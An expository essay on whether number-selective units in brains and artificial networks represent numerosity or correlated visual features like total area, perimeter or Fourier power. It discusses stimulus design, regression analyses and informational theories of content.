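# Whether a neural unit represents number or a stimulus feature correlated with it

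## What is being asked of a number-selective unit

Some neurons fire most when a particular number of items is in view. A cell in a monkey's frontal cortex might fire most at four dots, less at three or five, and barely at all at one, while a cell beside it fires most at two. Researchers have recorded such cells in monkeys, birds and people, and have found nodes with similar responses in artificial neural networks, including some that nobody had trained to judge number. The property at issue is numerosity, the number of items in a set as an animal perceives it or an instrument measures it without using number words or numerals.

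The first cell seems to represent four, but it could fire in the same pattern if it followed some other property of the image, because number never changes alone. Adding a dot to a screen increases the total area of the dots unless the dots shrink. The dots also have to sit closer together or spread over more of the screen, and the contrast in the image changes. Deciding whether the cell represents number or one of these other properties takes experiments and some account of what it is for a cell to represent one thing rather than another, which is an old question in philosophy.

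A unit is a single neuron in a brain or a single node in an artificial network. A unit is number-selective if its response varies with numerosity and it passes some test of insensitivity to other features. The term describes how the unit behaved in the test, without implying that it represents number or anything else.

### Tuning curves

*The neuronal code for number* (Nieder, 2016), a review of the field, describes the usual experiment with monkeys. The monkey holds a lever and looks at the centre of a screen. A sample of dots appears for half a second, the screen is empty of dots for a second, and then a test display appears. The monkey has to respond if the test display has the same number of dots as the sample. Each number appears in many different arrangements, so the monkey cannot succeed by memorising pictures. During the task, an electrode records the impulses of one cell. The experimenter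 averages the cell's firing rate over all trials with the same number of dots and plots the averages against number to get the unit's tuning curve. Firing on any single trial is noisy, so the smooth curve appears only after many repetitions.

A tuned unit responds most strongly to one number, its preferred numerosity, and its response falls off on both sides, so its tuning curve is bell-shaped. Nieder reports that these curves are more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where two and eight are equally far from four.

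A monotonic unit's response only rises or only falls as number increases. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, showed monkeys between 2 and 32 dots and found 35 cells sensitive to number, of which 30 fired most at the smallest or the largest number shown. The range was deliberately wide because, with displays of one to five dots, a cell that peaks at nine looks just like a cell whose response keeps rising.

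Monotonic and tuned responses may be stages of one process. In several models that Roitman and colleagues describe, monotonic units add up the items and pass their output to tuned units. If a tuned unit is excited by a signal that rises at low numbers and inhibited by one that rises at higher numbers, it will respond most to a number in between, and the weights of the two inputs determine which number that is. If the inputs follow a correlate of number, the tuned unit will too, even if its response has a clear peak.

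### The standard inference

Nieder's review also states the rule that much of this work uses to infer from a tuning curve that a neuron represents number. He grants that number is tied to other features and that holding one of them constant makes another vary. For example, an experimenter can hold total area constant only by making each dot smaller as the number of dots increases, so the cell might be responding to dot size. He proposes controlling one feature after another in separate sets of displays. If the cell responds equally in all of them, "it is safe to conclude that the neuron responds to number".

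The rule is still in use, now as a statistical test. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, recorded from a visual region of the pigeon forebrain while two birds matched displays of one to five dots. Each session used a standard set of displays and one control set, which held density, total area or total perimeter constant. A cell counted as number-selective if, for at least 300 continuous milliseconds, its firing rate varied with number, did not differ significantly between the two sets, and showed no significant interaction (the effect of number did not detectably depend on which set the bird was looking at). Wu and colleagues claim only that their cells encoded number independently of the one feature controlled in that session. A cell that passed in an area session might have failed in a density session.

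Part of the test is finding no difference, and an experiment can easily miss a difference that exists. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, list the ways this can happen: the measurement may be too coarse, the statistical test may have too little power, or the cell may depend on the feature in a way too complicated for the test to detect. They call such null results only suggestive.

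A feature that nobody thought to vary is a worse problem, since more data will not help. Pohl and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a neural response that represents ripeness, using a variety of apple that is red when ripe and green when not. A response to colour would look like a response to ripeness. Testing apples that stay green when ripe would reveal the difference. Similarly, researchers can test for the equal response that Nieder asks for only across the displays they have made.

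### Covariation, causation and representation

"Responds to number" is also a loose phrase. Shortly after stating the rule, Nieder writes that arrangement, density and total area had no effect on firing, "confirming that the neurons represented numerosity". That inference can combine three different claims. The first is that the response covaries with number, meaning that the two change together across some set of displays. The second is that number causes the response, so that a different number would have produced a different response if everything else relevant had stayed the same. The third is that the unit represents number. A tuning curve supports the first claim for the displays in the experiment, but the other two need more evidence.

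Pohl and colleagues remark that causation is seldom an issue on the stimulus side, because the experimenter sets the stimulus. That seems right about the display as a whole, but it leaves open which property of the display caused the unit's response, since adding a dot also either increases the total dot area or shrinks every other dot.

Proving that number causes a unit to fire would not settle what the unit represents either. In the apple example, ripeness changes the colour and the colour changes the firing, so ripeness is a cause of the firing whether the cell represents ripeness or only colour. Number may affect firing in the same way, with four objects producing an image of a certain overall contrast and the contrast exciting the cell. A cell's firing can also have causes that nobody thinks it represents. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, give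 the example of neurons in the visual system, which respond to mechanical pressure as well as to light. Scientists say these neurons represent light because, by convention, only the response to light is tied to the function of seeing.

### Content and error

The content of a representation is what it is about, and this determines when the representation is correct. A map of Lyon with the river in the wrong place is still a map of Lyon, but an inaccurate one. A state misrepresents when it occurs but what it represents is absent, as when a state that means "four" occurs with five items present.

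A state is about something, in the sense that matters here, only if it can be wrong, and neither covariation nor causation allows for error. Suppose that on a dim screen five dots sometimes trigger the firing that four dots usually produce. The firing is then slightly less correlated with four, and five dim dots are among its causes. If a state's content is whatever causes it, the firing means "four, or five in poor light". It is therefore correct for the five dots, and for anything else that ever triggers it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

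Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, set four conditions for neural activity to represent something. The activity must correlate with the thing, affect behaviour, and play a role in producing that behaviour that no other activity shares. It must also have a purpose, because only a purpose determines which thing the activity is supposed to correlate with when correlating with another would usually have worked as well. These conditions may not all be necessary, and requiring an exclusive role looks strict for a brain with so much redundancy. The standard of error that a purpose provides is harder to give up, because neuroscientists rely on one whenever they explain mistakes. Nieder reports that when monkeys choose wrongly in the matching task, cells fire less to their preferred number than on correct trials, and he infers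 that a monkey whose cells fail to encode a number properly is liable to confuse it with another. This explanation already assumes that the cells represent number.

Assigning content to a single unit is awkward because a unit that prefers four also fires at five, though less, and it would be odd to count every one of those impulses as an error. On Nieder's account, the brain has to estimate number from the relative activity of many cells with overlapping tuning curves. If a single unit has a state that means "four", the simplest candidate is firing at or near the peak of its tuning curve, and this definition is adequate for most purposes.

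### Three units with one tuning curve

Three examples, all of them simplified, show how much a tuning curve leaves open.

The area unit fires most when the dots on the screen cover a certain total area, whatever their number.

The Fourier unit fires most at one particular level of aggregate Fourier power. Any image can be broken down into striped patterns, coarse and fine, at every orientation, and aggregate Fourier power is the sum of the contrast that each pattern contributes. In *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022) calculated this power for dot displays. They found that at fixed contrast it follows number closely, rising roughly as the square root of number, while the size and spacing of the dots make little difference. They also found responses in early visual cortex that follow power more closely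 than number, but those responses rise steadily instead of peaking. The tuned responses they measured further along the visual pathway followed number better than power. A Fourier unit with a peak is therefore hypothetical, though one could be produced by weighting monotonic inputs.

The cross-format unit fires most at four items, whether they are shown together, shown one by one, or heard as sounds. The most similar cells are in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had learned to enumerate both dots and tones. According to Nieder, 11 per cent of the randomly selected cells there responded to the same number in a sequence of dots and a sequence of sounds. Sounds are a useful test because spatial frequency cannot confound them, as *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* points out. There is weaker evidence for a match between simultaneous and sequential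 dots. *Topographic maps representing haptic numerosity reveals distinct sensory representations in supramodal networks* cites recordings in which cells tuned to the same number in both formats were no more common than expected by chance, and a group that responded to number regardless of format emerged only after the monkey had finished enumerating.

Now suppose a badly chosen set of displays shows one to seven black dots, all of the same size and contrast and all on the screen at once. Each dot covers 100 pixels, the area unit responds most at 400 pixels, and the Fourier unit responds most at the power that four such dots produce. Total area and Fourier power both increase with every added dot, so we can replot any tuning curve for number against area or power without losing information. Given suitable tuning widths, all three units have exactly the same tuning curve, with its peak at four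 dots, and more recordings with these displays would not distinguish them.

Other displays do. The table gives the response that each unit's definition implies.

| Display | Area unit | Fourier unit | Cross-format unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard dots | peak | peak | peak |
| Five standard dots | below peak | below peak | below peak |
| Five dots, shrunk to cover 400 pixels in all | peak | as for five | as for five |
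| Four dots, each of half the standard area | as for two | peak | peak |
| Five standard dots at about nine-tenths of the contrast | as for five | peak | as for five |
| Four tones | no response | no response | peak |

The contrast in the fifth row follows from the square-root relation and from Paul and colleagues' further finding that power is proportional to the contrast between the dots and the background.

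Holding total area constant exposes the area unit, but the Fourier unit is much harder to detect. Paul and colleagues used displays with constant total area, constant dot size, constant total perimeter and dense grouping, and Fourier power followed number in much the same way in all four. A Fourier unit would therefore respond nearly equally across these controls, and by Nieder's rule it would be safe to conclude that it responds to number. Dimming the dots would reveal its dependence on power, unless an earlier stage divided the power by the average contrast of the items, a simple correction that Paul and colleagues suggest. With that correction, the unit would follow number across most ordinary displays by means of Fourier power. Adding another row to the table could no longer decide whether the unit represents power or represents number by way of power.

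Whether a unit represents number or a correlated feature affects how we describe its responses. In the third row, the area unit fires at its peak although five dots are present. This response is an error if the unit represents number, but not if it represents total area. If it is an error, the rest of the brain may act as though there were four dots. The distinction also affects what we expect on new displays. A researcher who mistakes a Fourier unit for a number unit will wrongly expect its response to stay the same when the contrast changes.

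The features that drive a unit can differ from what it represents, though. We need to know the features to predict how the unit will respond to an untried display, and its content to judge whether that response is an error. Baker and colleagues mention the many animals that flee from a looming dark shape. The neural activity behind the flight may correspond very well to a spreading dark patch, described in purely visual terms, yet most people would say it represents something dangerous, which a pattern of light is not. When a harmless shadow makes the animal flee, its visual system has detected the spreading patch correctly, so the activity is in error only if it represents danger.

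## Why number cannot be separated from every other feature

An experimenter who wants to know what drives a unit would like displays that differ in number and in nothing else. Geometry rules them out. If all the dots in a display are identical,

total area = number × item area

and if they lie inside some region of the screen, called the field,

density = number / field area.

When an array goes from four dots to eight, the area of each dot halves, the total area doubles, or both change by less. Eight dots in the same field also have twice the density, so keeping density constant requires doubling the field area. *Neural coding of numerousness* (Kobylkov, Zanon and colleagues, 2023) points out that sounds pose the same problem. Five tones last longer in total than two tones of the same length, so equalising the total duration requires shortening each tone or the gaps between them.

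Suppose a field of 400 units contains four dots, each with an area of 10 units. The table shows how the other features change when the number of dots increases to eight. The last row uses a compromise explained below.

| Display | Item area | Total area | Field area | Field area per dot | Total perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dots | 10 | 40 | 400 | 100 | 44.8 |
| Eight, same item area and field | 10 | 80 | 400 | 50 | 89.7 |
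| Eight, same total area and field | 5 | 40 | 400 | 50 | 63.4 |
| Eight, same item area and density | 10 | 80 | 800 | 100 | 89.7 |
| Eight, same total area and density | 5 | 40 | 800 | 100 | 63.4 |
| Eight, same Size and Spacing | 7.1 | 56.6 | 566 | 71 | 75.4 |

Total perimeter rises in every row. To keep it at 44.8, we would have to shrink each of the eight dots to an area of 2.5, which would halve the total area. No design avoids this trade-off, because a display of identical dots in a circular field has only three quantities to set: the number of dots, their radius and the radius of the field. These three determine every other feature in the table, and once number varies, the experimenter has only two left to set.

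### The stimulus space of DeWind and colleagues

DeWind, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the approximate number system*, wanted to measure how much the size and spacing of dots sway people's judgments of number. They spread the unavoidable change evenly, instead of holding one feature fixed and letting its partner absorb everything. Their framework defines two new quantities:

Size = total area × item area

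Spacing = field area × (field area / number)

Suppose Size, the product of item area and total area, is fixed at 400. Four dots then have an item area of 10 and a total area of 40, while eight dots have an item area of about 7.1 and a total area of about 56.6. Doubling the number multiplies total area by the square root of two and divides item area by the same amount. Saying "Size is constant" is therefore slightly misleading, because both of the ordinary size features change.

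Products turn into sums when we take logarithms, and the relations become easier to handle. Park, in *Flawed stimulus design in additive-area heuristic studies*, gives the full list, which includes:

log(total area) = ½ log(Size) + ½ log(number)

log(item area) = ½ log(Size) − ½ log(number)

log(total perimeter) = constant + ¼ log(Size) + ¾ log(number)

Each display can be represented as a point in a three-dimensional space whose axes are the logarithms of number, Size and Spacing. Each familiar feature increases along a particular direction in that space. The direction for total area is halfway between the number and Size axes, while the direction for total perimeter is much closer to the number axis. The experimenter picks displays evenly from a cube in this space so that number is uncorrelated with both Size and Spacing.

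Number still correlates with nearly every other feature. If the three axes have equal ranges, the equations imply a correlation of about 0.71 between log number and log total area, and of about 0.95 between log number and log total perimeter. Choosing different axes changes these correlations but does not remove the confound. Park discusses an alternative that defines Size as total perimeter times item perimeter, which reduces the second correlation. For identical dots, though, that product equals 4π times total area, so using it makes number independent of total area. It also widens the range of total areas and makes the dots shrink in full proportion as number rises.

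### What the regression measures

The even spread of displays makes it possible to estimate how much each axis contributes to a judgment. In the usual task a person sees two arrays and chooses the one with more dots. The regression models the probability of choosing the array on the right:

P(right) = Φ(β₀ + β_N log₂ r_N + β_Size log₂ r_Size + β_Spacing log₂ r_Spacing)

Each r is the ratio of the right array to the left one on that axis. The cumulative normal function Φ converts the sum into a probability, and β₀ accounts for any general preference for one side. A person who used number alone would have coefficients of zero for Size and Spacing. The larger the number coefficient, the closer two numbers can be before the person starts to confuse them. A positive Size coefficient means that, when number is equal, the person tends to choose the array with the larger dots.

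The number coefficient is easy to misread on its own. Imagine someone who ignores number and always picks the array with more total area. Because log total area is half log number and half log Size, this person's coefficients for number and Size will be equal, and both will be positive. The same would happen with a neuron if we replaced choices with firing rates. A unit whose response rose steadily with total area would show a perfectly reliable effect of number. (The area unit has a peak, so it needs a model in which the response peaks at one value of the weighted sum, but the weights have the same meaning.)

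The coefficients therefore have to be read together, as an arrow in the space. The feature whose direction lies closest to the arrow best describes the judgment. Park reanalysed data from Tomlinson, DeWind and Brannon, who had asked one group of adults which array had more total area and another group which had more dots. The area group's coefficients were 1.06 for number and 1.40 for Size, which puts the arrow about 8 degrees from total area. The number group's coefficients were 4.62 and 0.09, which puts its arrow about 1 degree from number.

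Park then ran the area judgments again with different predictors. With total perimeter in place of Size, the coefficient for number went from 1.06 to −3.13. Anyone looking at that figure alone might conclude that people see more numerous arrays as smaller in area. Yet the two regressions describe the same behaviour. Total perimeter had a coefficient of 5.596 and contains three-quarters of log number, so the overall weight on number is 5.596 × ¾ − 3.135, or 1.06 again. (Park found small discrepancies when converting between versions and suspected the correlated predictors, but with the weights in his own list the conversion is exact.)

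Some features are so close to number that they are hard to separate from it even with good data. The number and total perimeter directions are only about 18 degrees apart, and the choices of children who judged number in the Tomlinson experiment fell almost exactly halfway between them. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, applied the full regression to 40 adults. The adults' choices were closest to number, at 10.8 degrees, and next closest to total perimeter, at 18.4, but only five of the 40 people showed no detectable influence of Size or Spacing. The researchers also tested 144 artificial networks that had learned from unlabelled dot images, using a simple classifier to compare numbers from the networks' activity. After one pass through the images, the networks' choices were closer to total perimeter than to number. After 200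 passes, they were clearly closer to number, at 4.5 degrees.

The choice of displays matters as much as the mathematics. Yousif and Keil had claimed that when people compare total areas, they actually compare the summed heights and widths of the items, which for dots is equivalent to total perimeter. Park examined one of their stimulus sets and found that differences in number correlated at −0.81 with differences in true area and at 0.92 with differences in summed heights and widths. A regression cannot reliably separate the effects of predictors that are so strongly correlated. In the Tomlinson experiment, which used balanced displays, adults' judgments were closest to true total area. Park proposes that interference from number produced the opposite result with the skewed displays, which is plausible but hypothetical.

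### What combined control sets exclude

Most single-unit recordings have used separate control sets of the kind Nieder recommends, with one or two features held constant in each, which is simpler than sampling the full space. Kobylkov and colleagues suggest alternating displays of identical items with displays that equalise the confounding quantity. A unit that depended on total area alone would respond equally to every number in a constant-area set, so if its response changes with number there, total area alone cannot be the explanation. The experimenter can repeat this argument for item area, perimeter, density and any other listed feature, but it excludes each one only as the sole cause.

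In every set, however, some other feature still changes with number. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features* quantifies this for five kinds of display common in human brain imaging. With total area constant, item area correlated at −0.89 with the logarithm of number. The researchers then predicted responses in the parietal cortex from each feature's changes over time, and compared those predictions with the predictions from number. This comparison is more demanding than asking whether the response persists under each control, because a rival feature has to predict the actual responses in all the displays.

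A weighted mixture of features can also get through the controls. For identical discs,

(total perimeter)² / total area = 4π × number.

The first table confirms this, since 44.8² / 40 is about 50 and every row with eight dots gives about 100. A unit that followed this ratio would use only the amount of edge and the amount of filled surface, but its response would track number exactly in any set of identical discs, including constant-area and constant-perimeter sets. If the unit's weights were slightly different, its response would change with number at slightly different rates in each set, and a small experiment could miss the difference. Changing the shapes would show that the unit does not represent number. Four identical squares have a ratio of 64 and five identical discs have a ratio of about 63, so the unit would respond to them in much the same way. Discs of unequal sizes have a lower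 ratio than the same number of equal discs, so the unit would respond as if there were fewer of them.

This example is artificial, but there is good evidence that people combine features. Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012), in *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, asked participants to estimate the number of dots in displays where visual features had been controlled one at a time, so that no single feature was informative about number. The features influenced the estimates anyway.

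Sampling the whole stimulus space closes much of this gap. If a unit's response to each number of dots is the same at every combination of Size and Spacing, then no mixture of dot radius, field radius and number can explain its responses unless that mixture is equivalent to number. This sampling does not rule out quantities, such as the perimeter ratio, that coincide with number because all the items are identical discs.

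The coincidence may also come from a feature that nobody listed, like colour in the apple example. Shape, contrast and the clumping of dots have no axis in the space. At fixed contrast, aggregate Fourier power follows number so closely that a unit driven by it would look almost unbiased.

The unit might also follow a different feature in each set, responding to shrinking items when total area is constant and to growing total area when the items stay the same size. Visual systems adapt to what they have been seeing, so this rule seems less contrived than it would for a fixed circuit. Park cites experiments in which activity in early visual cortex barely changed with Size or Spacing while all three axes varied equally, but did change with either one when it alone varied. Showing each control set in a separate block could therefore create the sensitivity that the experimenter is trying to exclude.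 Mixing the sets within a block helps, since the unit then has no long run of displays from one set to adapt to. The cross-format unit could in principle also follow different features, such as total area for dots and total duration for tones, but its response to each would have to peak at the value that goes with four.

Averaging over control sets can hide such effects. In *Visual stimulus parameters seriously compromise the measurement of approximate number system acuity*, Szűcs, Nobes and colleagues (2013) tested seven-year-olds and adults with stricter controls than usual. Under these controls, the visual cues rose with number on some trials but not on others. A cue that rises with number on half the trials and falls on the other half has no overall correlation with number, but it is still informative on every trial to anyone who can tell which half the trial belongs to. It is better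 to analyse the two kinds of trial separately. An analysis of variance across control sets, the usual test for units in artificial networks, does this only if it includes the interaction between number and set and has enough data to detect it.

### Number in photographs and counting books

Number correlates with other visual features partly because experimenters draw identical dots on a screen. In photographs, by contrast, one nearby elephant may cover more of the image than ten distant ones.

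Sanford and Halberda (2024), in *Non-numerical features fail to predict numerical performance in real-world stimuli*, measured how closely number correlates with other features in two collections of images. Each image showed between one and ten objects. They scanned 49 children's counting books and kept 470 illustrations. They also took 499 photographs of birds, sheep and motorcycles from MSCOCO, a large public collection used in computer vision. They reduced every image to black silhouettes, then measured total area, total perimeter and the convex hull, which is the smallest outline without dents that encloses all the objects. The table gives the share of the variation in number that each feature accounts for.

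| Feature | Counting books | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Total area | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Convex hull | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Total perimeter | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| Average item area | 22.0% | 18.2% |
| Average item perimeter | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| Best model using the three totals | 27.4% | 58.3% |

Total area, the feature that experimenters control most often, barely predicts number in either collection. Combinations of features predict it much better, at least in photographs, where a single component that was high when perimeter was large relative to area accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in number. This component resembles the ratio that gives number exactly for identical discs, because cutting a fixed amount of surface into more pieces creates more edge, whatever the pieces are.

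Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2024), in *Estimating the distribution of numerosity and non-numerical visual magnitudes in natural scenes*, automated the measurements so that they could cover many more kinds of object. In each photograph, a language model that accepts images named the objects, a second program located them and a third traced their outlines. In both MSCOCO and another collection, PASCAL, photographs with more objects had smaller objects, packed more densely, within a larger hull. Total area was again not strongly related to number. Small numbers were far more common than large ones, and only 0.08 per cent of the images had more than 40 items.

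Hou and colleagues used only images with more than four objects, and they averaged all the images with the same number before correlating. Averaging removes the differences between individual photographs, so these correlations exaggerate how well item size would predict number in any one scene. Their counts also differed from those of human annotators by 3.8 objects on average, although some of the mistakes were the annotators'. Studies also define density differently. Hou and colleagues divide number by the hull and find that density rises with number, whereas Sanford and Halberda divide total area by the hull and find that it falls. An experimenter who reports a control for density therefore needs to say which definition they used.

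Sanford and Halberda also tested whether people estimate number better when other features are more informative. Adults saw images from one collection for 0.8 seconds each and estimated the number of objects. They did worse with the photographs, although they should have done better if they had relied on area, perimeter and hull. The spread of their estimates was about 17 per cent of the number for photographs and 7 per cent for counting books. A similar gap appeared with silhouettes and with children aged five to nine.

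Sanford and Halberda conclude that even a combination of such features cannot be the perceptual basis of number, but their experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Objects overlapped in 37 per cent of the photographs and only 16 per cent of the illustrations, and the researchers accept that overlap, which makes objects harder to count by any method, may be the main reason for the difference. The features also made a small but significant contribution to adults' estimates in the photographs, even after allowing for the true number, but made none in the counting books. The result is still evidence against the simple view that people estimate better wherever the other features are more informative.

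### Controlled or natural displays

The case for controlled displays is that they separate explanations that ordinary scenes do not. If perimeter relative to area is usually correlated with number, a unit that tracks one will usually respond like a unit that tracks the other. We can tell which feature the unit tracks only by using a display like the four squares, where the usual relationship does not hold. The test is informative even if an animal would never see such a display. An engineer who wants to know whether a thermostat responds to temperature or humidity will test it in a hot, dry chamber even if the house is never hot and dry.

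Hou and colleagues argue for using natural displays. They suggest that visual systems learn how number correlates with other features and sometimes use those features in its place, and that a cue may bias judgment more when a display departs further from the usual pattern. Strongly controlled displays might therefore produce biases that rarely arise in ordinary life. If the unit failed on four squares and five discs, we would learn that it uses a shortcut, but little about how often that shortcut leads to errors with birds in a tree or fruit on a branch.

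Identifying the feature that drives a unit requires controlled displays rather than photographs. To measure how reliably the unit's response varies with number, researchers should use displays that match the surroundings in which the animal lives or the network will be used. Existing photographs are a poor match for an animal's surroundings. People chose what to photograph and how to frame it, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, and neither a monkey nor an infant sees the world from a photographer's position. Hou and colleagues propose using video recorded from the viewpoint of infants and freely moving animals, although its low resolution and blur would make the objects harder to measure.

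The two tests can give different results for the same unit. In Sanford and Halberda's photographs, a unit that followed total area would be an almost useless indicator of number, since total area accounts for less than one per cent of the variation in number. A unit that followed perimeter relative to area would be a fairly good indicator, but it would still not distinguish four squares from five discs.

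## Content as information carried

When a unit is a good indicator of number, anyone who sees it fire can infer something about how many items are present. Informational theories of content start from this relation and hold that a state represents what it carries information about. Because a state indicates many things at once, such a theory has to specify which of them the state represents. It also has to allow for the state to be wrong.

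The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the relation its best-known definition in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) restates it in terms of probability. A signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A unit's firing therefore carries the information that there are four dots only if there are always four dots when it fires.

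Certainty is a strict requirement, but any lower threshold causes problems. Suppose the threshold were 91 per cent. One unit's firing might make it 91 per cent probable that there are four dots, and a later unit's firing might make it 91 per cent probable that the first unit fired. Given only the later unit's firing, the probability of four dots could be about 83 per cent, so the later unit would not carry the information that there are four dots, even though each step met the threshold. With a threshold below certainty, a signal could also carry the information that there are four dots and the information that the dots are black without carrying the information that there are four black dots.

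Dretske makes the requirement of probability 1 easier to meet by treating stable background conditions as fixed. Nobody reading a voltmeter, for example, allows for the chance that its spring has lost its stiffness. A neuron's trial-to-trial noise is harder to set aside because it is always present. If a cell sometimes fires at the same rate for five dots as for four, that rate strictly carries neither the information that there are four dots nor the information that there are five. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, but not one that ruins Dretske's general plan.

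Dretske also requires the dependence to be lawful. If all the spheres in some region happened to be plastic, a state could depend on an object's being a sphere without depending on its being plastic. An experimenter who gives every four-dot display a large total area creates the same kind of accidental correlation. A unit that responds to total area would also fire for two large dots if the experiment included them, so its firing does not carry the information that there are four dots.

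Even with these restrictions, a signal carries a lot of information. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. In one of Dretske's examples, you glance around a well-lit room and your visual experience contains the information that 28 people are there, although you could only guess how many you saw. On his view, recognition begins when a system discards information, as a program for reading the letter A discards the letter's size and colour. The retina carries information about number along with nearly everything else in the image. A number-selective unit is interesting because it has lost most of that other information.

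### The disjunction problem

The disjunction problem applies to informational theories of content as much as to causal ones. Suppose a unit fires whenever four dots appear, and also whenever five dots appear close together. If its content is the information it carries, the unit represents "four dots or five crowded dots", so it never misrepresents the stimulus.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who named the problem, proposed a solution based on which causes of a state depend on which others. The problem also arises for artificial networks. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply it to studies that compare these networks by how similarly their internal activity varies across inputs. Even a close match on that measure leaves open whether a given state in either network means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light".

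In Dretske's 1981 account, a neural structure acquires its content during learning, from the kind of information it develops to carry. Dretske knew that information cannot be false, but he did not simply equate it with the content of a belief, and his account allows for error when later instances of the structure fail to carry that information. For example, a monkey might learn to match four dots without ever seeing five crowded ones. If it first saw five crowded dots after training and matched them to four, it would be making a mistake.

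This depends on what information the unit carried during training. Five crowded dots would have triggered the unit then if they had appeared, and Dretske says that information depends on lawful relations rather than on which stimuli happen to appear. By that standard, the unit already carried only the disjunctive information during training. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián also report wide agreement that appealing to a learning period faces daunting problems, and they suspect that the original difficulties recur within that period.

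### Measuring the dependence

Later informational theories give up certainty and compare degrees of dependence. The usual measure is mutual information. For a unit's response R and a property X of the display, it is

I(R; X) = Σ p(r, x) log₂ [p(r, x) / (p(r) p(x))]

where the sum runs over every combination of a response r and a value x. The result, in bits, is the average reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from learning the response. It is zero when the two are independent. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for an observer who already knows some other property Y:

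I(R; X | Y) = Σ p(y) Σ p(r, x | y) log₂ [p(r, x | y) / (p(r | y) p(x | y))]

In a hypothetical set of displays, each has either two or four dots and either a small or a large total area. The two numbers are equally common, and so are the two areas, but number and area match (two dots with the small area, or four with the large) in 90 per cent of the displays.

| | Small area | Large area |
|---|---|---|
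| Two dots | 45% | 5% |
| Four dots | 5% | 45% |

A unit fires for every display with a large area and for no others. Its response shows which of two equally likely areas is present, so it carries 1 bit about area. It also carries 0.53 bits about number, because there are four dots on 90 per cent of the occasions when it fires. I(R; number | area) is zero, because once we know the area, we know whether the unit fires, and the response adds nothing about number. I(R; area | number) is 0.47 bits, because the response still distinguishes large areas from small ones among displays with the same number of dots.

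These figures are reversed for a unit that fires only for four dots. It carries 1 bit about number, 0.53 bits about area, and nothing about area once number is known. The two units respond differently only to the tenth of the displays in which number and area are mismatched. If number and area always matched, each unit would carry 1 bit about both properties, and neither would carry any information about one property once the other was known. It would then be impossible to tell the units apart with any amount of data from those displays.

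The two conditional measures correspond to what experimenters look for in control sets. If the response still varies with number when area is held constant, I(R; number | area) is above zero. If displays with the same number produce the same response regardless of area, I(R; area | number) is zero. We can call a unit sensitive to number and insensitive to area only if both conditions hold.

The figures depend on the displays as well as on the unit. If number and area matched in only half of the displays, the area unit would still carry 1 bit about area but none about number. It would probably carry very little information about number in Sanford and Halberda's photographs, where total area barely predicted number.

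### Content as the strongest dependence

Marius Usher, a psychologist, proposed in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even when something else did cause it this time. Artiga and Sebastián write the theory as two inequalities. A state R represents S only if

P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every rival candidate S′

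P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every rival state R′

In the worked example, the area unit fires with probability 1 when the area is large and 0.9 when there are four dots, so large area is the better candidate for the unit's content. Errors are possible because the unit may fire when the area is not large. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, regards such errors as a normal result of noisy categorisation, which can occur without any malfunction in the brain.

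The inequality between candidates also rules out the disjunction. Suppose a unit fires for 90 per cent of four-dot displays, 60 per cent of displays with five crowded dots, and nothing else. Its probability of firing for "four or five crowded" must lie between 60 and 90 per cent, so "four" scores higher. But the same comparison also favours candidates that are too narrow. If the unit fires for 95 per cent of four-dot displays at high contrast, "four high-contrast dots" scores higher than "four dots". Usher compares only the kinds that a system knows, which might exclude the narrower candidate, but then something other than the statistics must determine which kinds those are.

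Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, distinguishes the referent of a neural state, which is the thing it is about, from its content, the properties it ascribes to that thing. The referent is the set of causes on which the neural responses depend most strongly under all stimulus conditions, as measured by average mutual information, excluding anything that belongs to the computational description of the nervous system itself. The content depends on a decoder, the rule that best recovers the stimulus from the activity. To find out what a group of neurons is about, he suggests measuring how their responses covary with features of the environment, so number and area can be compared as candidates.

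Averaging the information over all displays brings back the problem of disjunctive content. Suppose that 20 per cent of the displays shown to the unit just described have four dots, 5 per cent have five crowded dots, and the rest never trigger it. Its response carries about 0.46 bits about whether there are four dots, and about 0.58 bits about whether there are four dots or five crowded ones. The second figure is larger because the disjunction covers every display that makes the unit fire.

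Eliasmith discusses a "dog" state that a cat sometimes triggers. He argues that the cat is not part of what this state is about, because across all conditions the cat depends more strongly on the "cat" state. A unit tuned to five might similarly exclude the crowded dots from what another unit represents, but the other unit's meaning would then depend on whether the brain also contained the unit tuned to five. Eliasmith also rejects candidates that include a viewing condition, such as "this cat in this light", because the dependence has to hold under all conditions. But crowding is a property of the display, as number is. Classifying it as a viewing condition assumes that number is the property being represented, and Eliasmith accepts that conditions and properties of the referent can be hard to separate.

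He is more persuasive on how to describe errors. He argues that representations are better or worse depending on their accuracy and precision, and that dividing them sharply into right and wrong requires choosing a standard. For example, someone who remembers a black dog may still pick the wrong shade from a set of colour swatches. This view fits a unit that responds most strongly to four items and more weakly to five, because its extra impulses at five look more like imprecision than a series of false reports.

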